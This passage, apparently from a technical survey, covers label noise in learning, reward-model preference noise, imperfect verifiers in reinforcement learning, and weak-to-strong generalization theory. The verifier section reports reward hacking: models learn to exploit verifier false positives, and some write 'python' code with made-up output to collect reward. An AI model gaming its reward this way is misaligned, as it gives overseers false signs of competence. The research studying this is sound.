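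Larger budgets favoured labelling new examples over relabelling old ones. For decision trees on the simulated data, labelling each example once overtook relabelling at about 4,000 labels when the labellers were 55% accurate and at about 60,000 when they were 75% accurate. Relabelling helped most with moderately accurate labellers, since very good labels need little improvement and voting improves very poor ones slowly. Lin, Mausam and Weld later developed methods, in *Re-Active Learning* (2016), that choose between relabelling an old example and labelling a new one as labelling proceeds.

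Both comparisons assumed independent errors, so neither covers the mistakes that labellers share.

### Errors that better labels cannot remove

Even with perfect labels, a least-squares student has an excess error of A, its own approximation error. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved target cannot match the curve, however accurate the labels are.

A larger model can reduce A and so make label quality more important. The table below compares the 100-feature student with a 200-feature student whose approximation error is 0.01. Both train on 10,000 examples with the same label errors.

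| Part of the excess error | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error A | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Systematic label error B | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Label-noise variance | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Total with perfect labels | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Perfect labels would remove 38% of the smaller student's excess error and 80% of the larger one's. The larger student also gains more in absolute terms (0.04 against 0.03), because its extra features pick up more of the noise. A disappointing gain from better labels on the smaller student therefore does not rule out a worthwhile gain on the larger one.

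Two checks help distinguish A from B. If a student trained on plenty of data still disagrees with its source's labels on new inputs by more than the labels' random noise would explain, its approximation error is probably large. If it matches those labels well but disagrees with a small set of trusted labels, it has probably learned the source's systematic errors.

Language models can express very complicated targets, so label errors could plausibly cause much of their remaining error. Recent experiments have tested this with preference labels, automatic checkers and corrected training data.

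### Preference labels for reward models

A reward model scores a response by how much people would prefer it. Its training labels come from a person or another model choosing the better of two responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

Experiments on noise in these labels usually vary random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a standard protocol that swaps the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation with small networks (depth 4, width 64) in which noisier comparisons led to worse choices on clean test data and larger differences between runs, as one would expect if the noise mainly added variance.

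In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded preferences with clean labels averaged 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered the average to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance. Shifting labels along the graded scale lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

If arbitrary labels favour each response equally often, replacing half of the original labels with arbitrary ones makes about a quarter of all labels wrong (η ≈ 0.25). By the effective-sample-size factor (1 − 2η)², each label is then worth a quarter of a clean one. By this estimate, the reward model would have lost roughly the same 8.6 points if it had trained on a quarter of the clean data.

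Real preference errors are less evenly spread. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) therefore gives each prompt and response x its own flip rate ρ(x). If ℓ(y) is the loss when the label is y, and y* is the correct label, the expected training loss at x is

(1 − ρ(x)) · ℓ(y*) + ρ(x) · ℓ(1 − y*)

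Where ρ(x) is above one half, the wrong label has the larger weight, and more data of the same kind only increase the model's confidence in it.

An average flip rate doesn't show whether the wrong labels are concentrated on certain prompts. If 20% of labels are wrong on every prompt, a reward model with enough data can still learn which response is better. If 60% are wrong on a third of the prompts and none on the rest, the average is still 20%, but the reward model will learn the wrong preference on that third, so it will be wrong more often than its labels. Tests that flip pairs uniformly at random cannot reveal this effect.

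### Imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. These marks serve as labels, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. The verifier may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a set of unit tests for code, or another language model. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

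Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model both as random flips with separate rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same description and show that the outcome depends on

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

J is the difference in expected reward between a right answer and a wrong one, and it equals 1 − 2η when the false-positive and false-negative rates are both η. In the theory, training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and makes them dominant if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise slows learning but does not change the final result.

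False negatives can slow training by more than a constant factor. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² without them, where t is the number of training steps, but only as 1/t with them. Reducing wrong answers tenfold with false negatives therefore takes ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise and found that training switched from learning to collapse at J = 0, as predicted. But training budgets are limited in practice, and noise lowered the final scores even when J was above 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives.

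Regularization can make the loss permanent. Many training methods add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the simplest version, which maximizes expected reward minus this penalty, training multiplies the initial odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). If the model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.25, it ends at 93% with clean rewards but at 55% when J is 0.4, however long training lasts. (Methods that rescale the rewards give different numbers.)

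The size of the loss from random flips varies widely between experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code. Its average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result with up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. Gupta and Joshi attribute less favourable figures to the same paper, including a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points when 10% of individual marks are flipped. They also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. In another study, random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the setting.

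Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that systematic verifier errors can do far more damage. In controlled experiments on decimal arithmetic, they trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, adding one kind of error at a time to an otherwise correct verifier.

| Verifier error | Kind | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips marks at a fixed rate | Random | Delay |
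| Rejects right answers in a common format | Systematic false negative | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Systematic false negative | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Systematic false positive | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Systematic false positive | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Systematic false positive | Collapse |

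The systematic error B stays constant in the least-squares example, but it can grow in reinforcement learning because the model's own answers determine what the verifier marks. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

False negatives did less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen began answering in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't avoid the false negatives and gets no useful signal there.

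The two trigger words had different effects because models that learned to write "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and made up its output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues checked whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training had exploited it. Common phrases led to collapse if the answers containing them were worse, and usually to a plateau if they were better.

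The verifier's initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to lower final accuracy. Some systematic errors do almost no harm, though. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak unit tests raised training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2, and false positives did not become more common during training.

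For the same reason, a more accurate verifier does not always help much. Gupta and Joshi report one that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another experiment, recovering right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected added about 2.6 points. Removing an error that the model would otherwise exploit can help much more. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to make learning slow down rather than plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

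### Correcting the data or collecting more

A verifier can also compare answers correctly and still give the wrong reward because the answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies this kind of error. Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked one of the data sets of supposedly wrong answers from those experiments and found that about 16% of the answers were right.

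After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose keys contained wrong answers the same model had produced. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than when trained on correct keys. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These errors are systematic and favour answers the model was already inclined to give. During training, the model earned much higher rewards when graded against the wrong keys than against the correct ones. The correction that Cai and colleagues had proposed for random flips did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. It assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, but a wrong key always rejects the right answer to its question.

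Much of the apparent conflict with Lv and colleagues therefore comes from the kind of error. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment consistently favoured one wrong answer, whereas flipped rewards do not. The choice of model and test also matters. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for putting its answer in the requested format worked at least as well as training it on the wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the same model's score on one mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for models from other families. The model may have seen some of the test problems before, since it could reconstruct the remaining text of more than half of them when given 60% of each. An experiment in which random rewards do nearly as well as correct ones provides little evidence about the value of correct labels on tasks that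 the model still has to learn.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used errors made by people. They drew 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on a test set whose own errors had also been corrected.

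Both versions contained the same number of examples, so the difference measures the value of quality at a fixed quantity, not how many more uncorrected examples would have produced the same gain. A direct test of that would compare the 600 corrected examples with several larger uncorrected sets. In the least-squares example, the gap between corrected and uncorrected data would close with more data if the errors were random and level off at B if they were systematic.

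In Subramanyam and colleagues' language-model experiment, a data set with half its samples randomly corrupted was about as useful for training as a clean one half its size. At that rate, cleaning the whole set helps about as much as doubling it, so cleaning is the better choice if it costs less than collecting and training on a second set of the same quality. Systematic errors have no such fixed rate, because the amount of extra data needed to match the gain from removing them rises with n until no amount is enough.

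## When a student can be more accurate than its teacher

A student that learns all of its teacher's systematic errors can at best match the teacher. In most of the earlier examples, the student's features could express every such error, so it learned them all. If a student cannot express some of the errors, it does not learn them and can become more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher is the weaker model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

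### The projection condition

Write the teacher's label at each input as g = f + e, where f is the truth and e is the teacher's fixed error. Suppose the student fits least squares to an unlimited number of these labels. Its prediction is then the projection Πg, the function closest to g among those its features can express, and its error is

Πg − f = Πe − (f − Πf)

The two pieces are perpendicular, so their mean squares add up. The teacher's error e also splits into two perpendicular pieces, Πe and e − Πe. This gives

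student's excess error = A + B_in

teacher's excess error = B_in + B_out

As before, A is the mean square of the part of the target that the student cannot express. B_in is the mean square of the teacher error that the student learns, and B_out is the mean square of the teacher error that it filters out. Because B_in appears in both lines, the student is more accurate than its teacher exactly when

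B_out > A

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this condition for any student that projects its labels in this way.

For example, let u and v be two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the student use only u. If the truth is u and the teacher's label is 1.2u + 0.3v, the teacher's excess error is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13. The student learns 1.2u, so its excess error is only 0.04. Now suppose the truth is u + 0.4v and the label is 1.2u + 0.7v. The teacher's excess error is still 0.13, but the student now misses the 0.4v term, which raises its excess error to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

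With a limited number of labels, the student also has estimation error. The part of the labels that it cannot express acts like noise. Let M be the mean square of that part, which is also the student's misfit with unlimited labels. If the student has d Gaussian features and this part varies independently of them, the earlier formula for sampling variance applies, and the condition for N labels becomes

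B_out > A + M · d/(N − d − 1)

Suppose d = 100, A = 0.01, M = 0.06, and B_in and B_out are both 0.05. The teacher's excess error is 0.10. The student's is 0.12 with 200 labels and 0.067 with 1,000, and it falls below the teacher's once the student has more than 251 labels. If the student can express the target exactly, then A = 0 and M = B_out, and the condition reduces to N > 2d + 1. A student with 100 features then needs more than 201 labels to be more accurate than the teacher, however large the filtered error is.

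The condition is exact only for a projection. Li and Cai give the example of a student whose penalty halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the teacher's label is 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct. If the teacher's label is 1, the student predicts 0.5 and is less accurate than its teacher.

### Gain and misfit

Measuring A or B_out requires knowing the truth, but measuring the misfit requires only the teacher's labels and the student's predictions. Let q = g − Πg be the disagreement at each input, and define the gain as the teacher's excess error minus the student's. Averaging over inputs gives

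gain = B_out − A = E[q²] − 2E[f · q] = misfit − 2E[f · q]

The disagreement q is perpendicular to every function the student can express. So if the student can express the target, E[f · q] is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general result. Their student is a pretrained network whose internal features stay fixed while its final layer learns from the teacher's labels. They show that the gain is at least as large as the misfit under three assumptions:

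- The loss is squared error.
- The student can express the target, which they call "realizability".
- The functions the student can express form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of two of its members.

For the proof, let s be the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's g. Take a small step of size t from s towards the truth f. By convexity, s + t(f − s) is still in the set, so it cannot be closer to g than s is:

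E[(g − s)²] ≤ E[(g − s − t(f − s))²]

Expanding the right side, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives E[(g − s)(f − s)] ≤ 0. Therefore

E[(g − f)²] = E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − f)²] − 2E[(g − s)(f − s)]

≥ E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − f)²]

In words, the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

The gain can exceed the misfit when the set of functions the student can learn has a boundary. Suppose the student must predict a constant between 0 and 1, the truth is 0.5, and the teacher always answers 1.5. The student predicts 1, so the misfit, its squared distance from the teacher, is 0.25. The teacher's squared error is 1 and the student's is 0.25, so the gain is 0.75.

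The result can fail without convexity. Suppose the student can only predict 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, the truth is 1, and the teacher always answers 0.4. The student picks 0 because it is closer to 0.4, and its squared error is 1 compared with the teacher's 0.36. But when Charikar and colleagues made the set non-convex in a simulation by adding a nonlinear function after the final layer, the gain still followed the misfit closely.

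Realizability is harder to satisfy with real data. In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, even when the student's features only approximated the right ones. Charikar and colleagues also trained students to predict properties of molecules, using labels from eight smaller networks on each of three data sets. If their assumptions had held, the student's error would have been at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. These are the averages for the largest teacher:

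| Data set | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| FreeSolv | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 |

The student's average error was above the predicted limit for all 24 combinations of teacher and data set. On ESOL, the limit was negative because the misfit was larger than the teacher's error. Charikar and colleagues attribute the excess over the limit to the error terms in a second theorem, which allows for a finite sample and a target that the student can only approximate. The approximation term grows with √A, so even a small A can matter.

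The limit was still useful for ranking teachers. The teacher with the lowest limit produced the most accurate student on Lipop and ESOL, but not on FreeSolv. Calculating the limit requires the teacher's true error, and therefore some clean labels.

### Why disagreement alone does not prove improvement

Suppose again that the student can use only u, and let the teacher's label be u + 0.3v. Whatever the truth is, the student learns u and the misfit is 0.09. The gain is 0.09 if the truth is u, because the student has removed the teacher's only error, and −0.09 if the truth is u + 0.3v, because the teacher was always right.

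Charikar and colleagues produced losses of this kind by swapping the roles of their networks. When shallow networks learned from the labels of deep ones, each student was less accurate than its teacher by about the amount of the misfit. The same happened with deep students and shallow teachers when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250. With so little data, the deeper networks learned worse features than the shallow ones, so a more expressive model is not always the stronger one.

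A limit on A makes the misfit more informative. From a more general result by Li and Cai, the gain must lie between

M − 2√(A · M) and M + 2√(A · M)

so the student is certain to be more accurate than the teacher if the misfit is more than four times A. If A is 0.01, a misfit of 0.09 means a gain between 0.03 and 0.15. A misfit of 0.02 leaves the sign open, with a gain between −0.008 and 0.048.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

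Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to Bregman divergences, a family of losses for which projection onto a convex set obeys a similar inequality. The family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. For a yes-or-no label, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

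Cross-entropy against the truth equals KL(truth‖prediction) plus a constant that depends only on the truth. If the student can express the truth and its functions form a convex set, then on average

student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student‖teacher)

This holds for a student that minimizes KL(student‖teacher), whereas ordinary training minimizes KL(teacher‖student). Swapping the arguments generally changes the value. For example, KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51 but KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37.

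Ordinary classifiers also violate the convexity assumption, because an average of two logistic regressions is usually not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic regressions on the student's fixed features. For two classes, the gain can then fall short of the misfit by an amount of order 1/√k.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the teacher and larger versions of GPT-2 as students. On all four text data sets, the students had a lower loss than the teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute this mainly to a failure of the realizability assumption, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss.

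The gain matched the misfit much better when they measured the loss against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels rather than against the truth. This supports their explanation but does not restore the guarantee, because a student can move closer to those predictions without moving closer to the truth. The guarantee also covers only the loss, so a student can improve its probabilities without giving more correct answers.

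### The posterior mean teacher

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the assumptions of convexity and realizability by averaging over many training runs of the teacher and the student. Different trained teachers could have led to the same trained student s. The average of those teachers' predictions at each input is what Xu and colleagues call the "posterior mean teacher", written ḡ here. For squared error, they show that

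student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual

residual = 2 · √(student's error) · √E[(s − ḡ)²]

This follows from writing g − f as (g − s) + (s − f), then squaring and averaging. The cross term is 2E[(g − s)(s − f)]. For any given student, s − f is fixed and g averages to ḡ, so the cross term equals 2E[(ḡ − s)(s − f)]. Its absolute value is at most the residual.

If the student's predictions match the average teacher prediction ḡ, the residual is zero and the gain equals the misfit, which is then the variance of the teacher's predictions around ḡ. The student averages out errors that arose by chance in its teacher's training, but it keeps any error that all such teachers share.

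The inequality has limited use for checking a particular student, because the residual depends on the student's true error and on ḡ, which is generally impossible to compute. The residual can also be large. If the student's error is 0.09 and its mean squared distance from ḡ is 0.01, the residual is 2 · 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.06, so only a misfit above 0.06 guarantees improvement. Xu and colleagues approximated ḡ by averaging several teachers, and students trained on that average had a lower test loss than students trained on a single teacher.

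They also work out a ridge-regression example in which the residual vanishes. The teacher is a linear model with d coefficients, which vary between training runs with variance V. The student has many more random features but only N labels, with N below d. As the numbers of coefficients, features and labels grow, the misfit approaches V(1 − N/d), so the student becomes more accurate than the teacher by that amount.

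The example is less encouraging than it sounds, because its assumptions make the average teacher's predictions shrink to zero. A single teacher's predictions are therefore almost entirely variance, and predicting zero everywhere would be more accurate than either the teacher or the student.

Xu and colleagues also compared ordinary cross-entropy with its reversed form, in which the student's output comes first. They trained six teacher-student pairs on each of two sets of preference labels. The reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs on HH-RLHF but for only one on CAI-Harmless, so the direction that suits the theory is not always more accurate in practice.

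### Equally accurate teachers with different students

The projection condition implies that a teacher's accuracy does not determine its student's accuracy. Li and Cai illustrate this with a student for which A is 2. The teacher's average squared error is 5, of which 4 lies in one direction and 1 in another. The student's accuracy depends on which of these directions it can express.

| Where the larger error lies | Teacher's error | Error the student learns | Student's error |
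|---|---|---|---|
| Outside what the student can express | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Inside what the student can express | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The more accurate of two teachers can therefore produce the less accurate student. If a student can express all of one teacher's error of 0.05 but only 0.01 of another teacher's error of 0.20, the second teacher's student is more accurate by 0.04.

When several teachers' labels are averaged, the weights that give the most accurate label also need not give the most accurate student. Li and Cai prove that the student's error above A can be arbitrarily many times larger with those weights than with the best ones for the student. In a simulation, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they did. All of Li and Cai's experiments are artificial and do not show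 how often real teachers differ this way.

Unlabelled data cannot settle the matter. In another of Li and Cai's examples, u, z and v are independent inputs equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v, and the teacher's label is 2u + z + v. The student learns 2u + z, with a misfit of 1. There are two possible truths, one the negative of the other:

| Truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
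|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The inputs, the labels, the trained student and the value of A, which is 1, are the same in both cases. A second teacher, with the label −2u + z − v, has the opposite gains. If the truth is u/2 + v, the best student comes from giving the first teacher a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and these weights swap if the truth is −(u/2 + v). No amount of unlabelled data or further training on the teachers' labels can show which weights to use.

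These teachers are very poor, since predicting zero everywhere would have an error of only 1.25. But the same problem can occur with a much more accurate teacher. The earlier teacher with the label u + 0.3v had an error of at most 0.09, and its labels also left the sign of the gain unknown.

### What clean labels must supply

In the formula gain = misfit − 2E[f · q], the only unknown is E[f · q], the average product of the truth and the disagreement. Someone with n clean labels can estimate it by multiplying each label by q at that input and averaging the results. In the example with two possible truths, q is v. At every input, f · q is at least 0.5 under one truth and at most −0.5 under the other, so a single noise-free label would show which truth holds.

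Determining whether the gain is positive or negative usually takes more labels. Li and Cai show that the number of clean labels needed grows as σ²/γ², where σ² is the noise variance and γ is the absolute value of the gain. A gain half as large therefore needs four times as many. This number doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so it can be far smaller than the number needed to train the student on clean labels.

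Choosing weights for m teachers is different because it depends on how the truth relates to the differences between their students. Estimating the unknown numbers, of which there are at most m − 1, from n clean labels adds an error of roughly (m − 1)σ²/n. With five teachers, σ² = 1 and 1,000 clean labels, this error is 0.004. Training a 100-feature student on the same clean labels alone would give a variance of 0.1.

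The best weighted average still has some error that more clean labels do not reduce. If that error is 0.05, training on clean labels alone becomes better at about 1,920 labels, where 100/n equals 0.05 + 4/n. The clean labels also need to cover the inputs on which the candidate students differ. A random sample can miss rare types of input, and extra unlabelled data will not make up for the missing labels.

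### Correcting wrong labels in classification

A classifier's answers are either right or wrong, so its errors do not split neatly into perpendicular parts. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses similarity between inputs instead. Its teacher always gives the same answer to the same input and may leave some inputs unlabelled. The student can improve on the teacher by correcting wrong labels and classifying the unlabelled inputs.

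One example is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and does no better than chance on the unlabelled reviews. A linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of sentences, is more accurate than the rule on the reviews the rule labels, and also does reasonably well on the rest.

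Lang and colleagues explain the difference with two properties:

- **Robustness.** Each input has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of a sentence. A student is robust at an input if it gives nearly all of the neighbours the same answer as the input itself.
- **Expansion.** Any large enough group of wrongly labelled inputs has many correctly labelled neighbours. With an expansion factor c, a group that makes up a share p of the wrongly labelled inputs has neighbours that make up more than c · p of the correctly labelled ones.

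Together, these properties mean that a student that copies the teacher's mistakes must also disagree with some of the teacher's correct labels. Suppose a teacher correctly labels 900 inputs of one class and mislabels the other 100, and c is 0.5. A perfectly robust student that copies 50 of the mistakes must give the same wrong answer to all the neighbours of those 50 inputs, including more than 225 correctly labelled ones. Copying removes 50 disagreements with the training labels but adds more than 225. A student that answers everything correctly disagrees with only the 100 wrong labels, so it fits the training data better.

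In this simplified case, copying raises the training error whenever c is above 1/9, the ratio of wrong to correct labels. This ratio is lower for a more accurate teacher, so the student needs less expansion to correct the teacher's mistakes.

The argument for unlabelled inputs is similar. If a robust student is wrong on many of them, it must also be wrong on their labelled neighbours, and those errors would show up in training. So a robust student that fits the labels well cannot be wrong on many unlabelled inputs, as long as those inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

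Several earlier analyses required the student to give the same answer on an input and all its neighbours. Lang and colleagues require this only on average. If a student's answers on an input and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time, then for at least 90% of inputs, its answer differs on at most 10% of the neighbours.

The argument fails when the teacher's mistakes form a cluster of their own. If a teacher calls every photograph of a wolf a dog, most neighbours of a mislabelled wolf are also mislabelled, and a student can easily copy the mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from a finite sample, and they report some evidence that it holds in real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope. The check requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so it also depends on clean labels.

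### The copying objection

One objection to weak-to-strong generalization is that a powerful enough student should copy its teacher. In Bayesian terms, the student starts with a set of candidate functions and shifts probability towards those that best predict the labels. If the teacher's own function is a candidate, no other function can predict the labels better, so with enough data the student should converge on it, including its errors.

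This can happen quickly. Suppose the only candidates are the truth and the teacher's function, their mean squared difference is 0.1, and the student's assumed noise variance is 1. Each label then adds 0.1/2 = 0.05 on average to the log odds in favour of the teacher's function. Even if the initial odds are a million to one in favour of the truth, the teacher's function becomes more probable after about 280 labels. Giving each label less weight only delays this, unless the total weight of all the labels is bounded.

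In the projection argument, if the student can express all of the teacher's error, then B_out = 0 and the gain is −A, which is never positive, so the student cannot be more accurate than the teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge the same limit in their theorem. If the teacher's function is among those the student can learn, the student becomes identical to the teacher, and both the misfit and the gain are zero.

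Making the student larger can therefore help at first and then hurt. A larger student misses less of the target, but it also filters out less of the teacher's error. The figures below illustrate this for a teacher whose excess error is 0.10.

| Student | A | B_out | Gain | Student's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Large | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
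| Able to express everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best student can express most of the target but little of the teacher's error. Good pretrained features could make this possible if the target is simple in terms of those features and the teacher's mistakes are not. Training the whole network instead of only its final layer lets the student change its features, which may let it express more of the teacher's mistakes.

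The neighbour argument has a similar limit. A student flexible enough to treat each input separately can copy a wrong label without changing its answers on neighbouring inputs, so there is no penalty for copying it.

However, a student with more candidate functions than its teacher may still have none that matches the teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher gives equal probability to two rules, one that answers yes to every question in a group and one that answers no, and draws each label independently. The labels then look like coin flips, and neither rule predicts them. To match the teacher, the student needs another candidate that gives each answer a probability of one half.

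The objection also depends on the student having enough labels and training to learn the teacher's function. Limited data, width or training time can stop a student from copying errors it could in principle represent.

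## Students of variance-dominated and bias-dominated teachers

A student that filters out some of its teacher's error can have lower error than the teacher by a constant factor at every amount of data. Its advantage can also grow with the amount of data, which gives its learning curve a larger scaling exponent than the teacher's. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for a larger exponent, which are easiest to meet when most of the teacher's error comes from noise in its own training labels.

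### Training in two stages

The teacher trains on n examples whose labels are the true values plus random noise. It has p_t random features and a ridge penalty λ_t. It then labels n_s new inputs with its predictions, adding no further noise. The student trains only on these labels, with its own p_s random features and penalty λ_s.

The random features are mixtures of underlying features, which are ordered from most to least variable. Wu and colleagues assume the same two power laws as Cui and colleagues, where α describes how fast the underlying features' variance falls and r describes how much the target concentrates on the leading ones. As before, s stands for 2α · min(r, 1).

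Two numbers, z_t and z_s, measure how finely the teacher and the student fit. Up to constant factors, the teacher fits the first n^(z_t) underlying features closely and shrinks the later ones towards zero. The student does the same with the first n^(z_s). The formulas are

n^(z_t) = min{(n/λ_t)^(1/α), n, p_t}

n^(z_s) = min{(n_s/λ_s)^(1/α), n_s, p_s}

so a strong penalty, a shortage of labels or a shortage of random features can each limit the fit. (The penalty here is added to the sum of the squared errors, so a λ of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1/n on their mean.)

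Suppose that both models have very many random features, and write n_s as n^g. If z_s is smaller than z_t, the parts of the excess error fall as powers of n with these exponents:

| Part of the excess error | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | s · z_t | s · z_s |
| Variance from label noise | 1 − z_t | The smaller of 1 − z_s and 1 + g − z_s − z_t |

The teacher's variance follows the least-squares rule dσ²/n, with n^(z_t) in place of d. The student's variance has two sources. The student copies the teacher's noise in the first n^(z_s) features, which gives the exponent 1 − z_s. The teacher's noise in the later features acts like random noise in the student's labels, and the student keeps about n^(z_s)/n_s of it, which gives the other exponent.

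If the student fits at least as finely as the teacher, its variance is of the same order as the teacher's and its bias is at least as large. The student can therefore have a better exponent than the teacher only if z_s is smaller than z_t, meaning that it fits more coarsely, although it can have more features.

### A teacher with too small a penalty

When α = 2 and r = 1/2, s = 2. A teacher with a constant penalty of 1 fits about n^(1/2) features, so z_t is 1/2. Its bias exponent is 1 and its variance exponent is 1/2, so it is variance-dominated and its error falls as n^(−1/2). The penalty is too small because it amounts to 1/n on the mean squared error, which shrinks faster than the best rate of n^(−2/3).

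A student trained on n of this teacher's labels with a penalty of n^(1/3) has z_s = 1/3. Its bias exponent is 2/3 and its two variance exponents are 2/3 and 7/6, so its error falls as n^(−2/3). If all constants are one, then with a million examples the teacher's error is 0.001 and the student's is 0.0001.

A rough calculation with a sharp cutoff shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the teacher estimates the first 1,000 coefficients from a million labels whose noise has variance 1. The noise adds a mean squared error of one millionth per coefficient. The student copies the first k of these estimates and sets the rest to zero. The part of the target it misses has a mean square of about 1/(2k²).

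| Coefficients kept | Target missed | Teacher noise kept | Student's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
| 300 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the student is a copy of the teacher. Keeping only 100 coefficients removes 0.0009 of teacher noise and loses 0.00005 of the target, so the student easily meets the projection condition. Keeping only 10 loses more of the target than it removes in noise. The student improves on this teacher if the exponent z_s is between 1/4 and 1/2.

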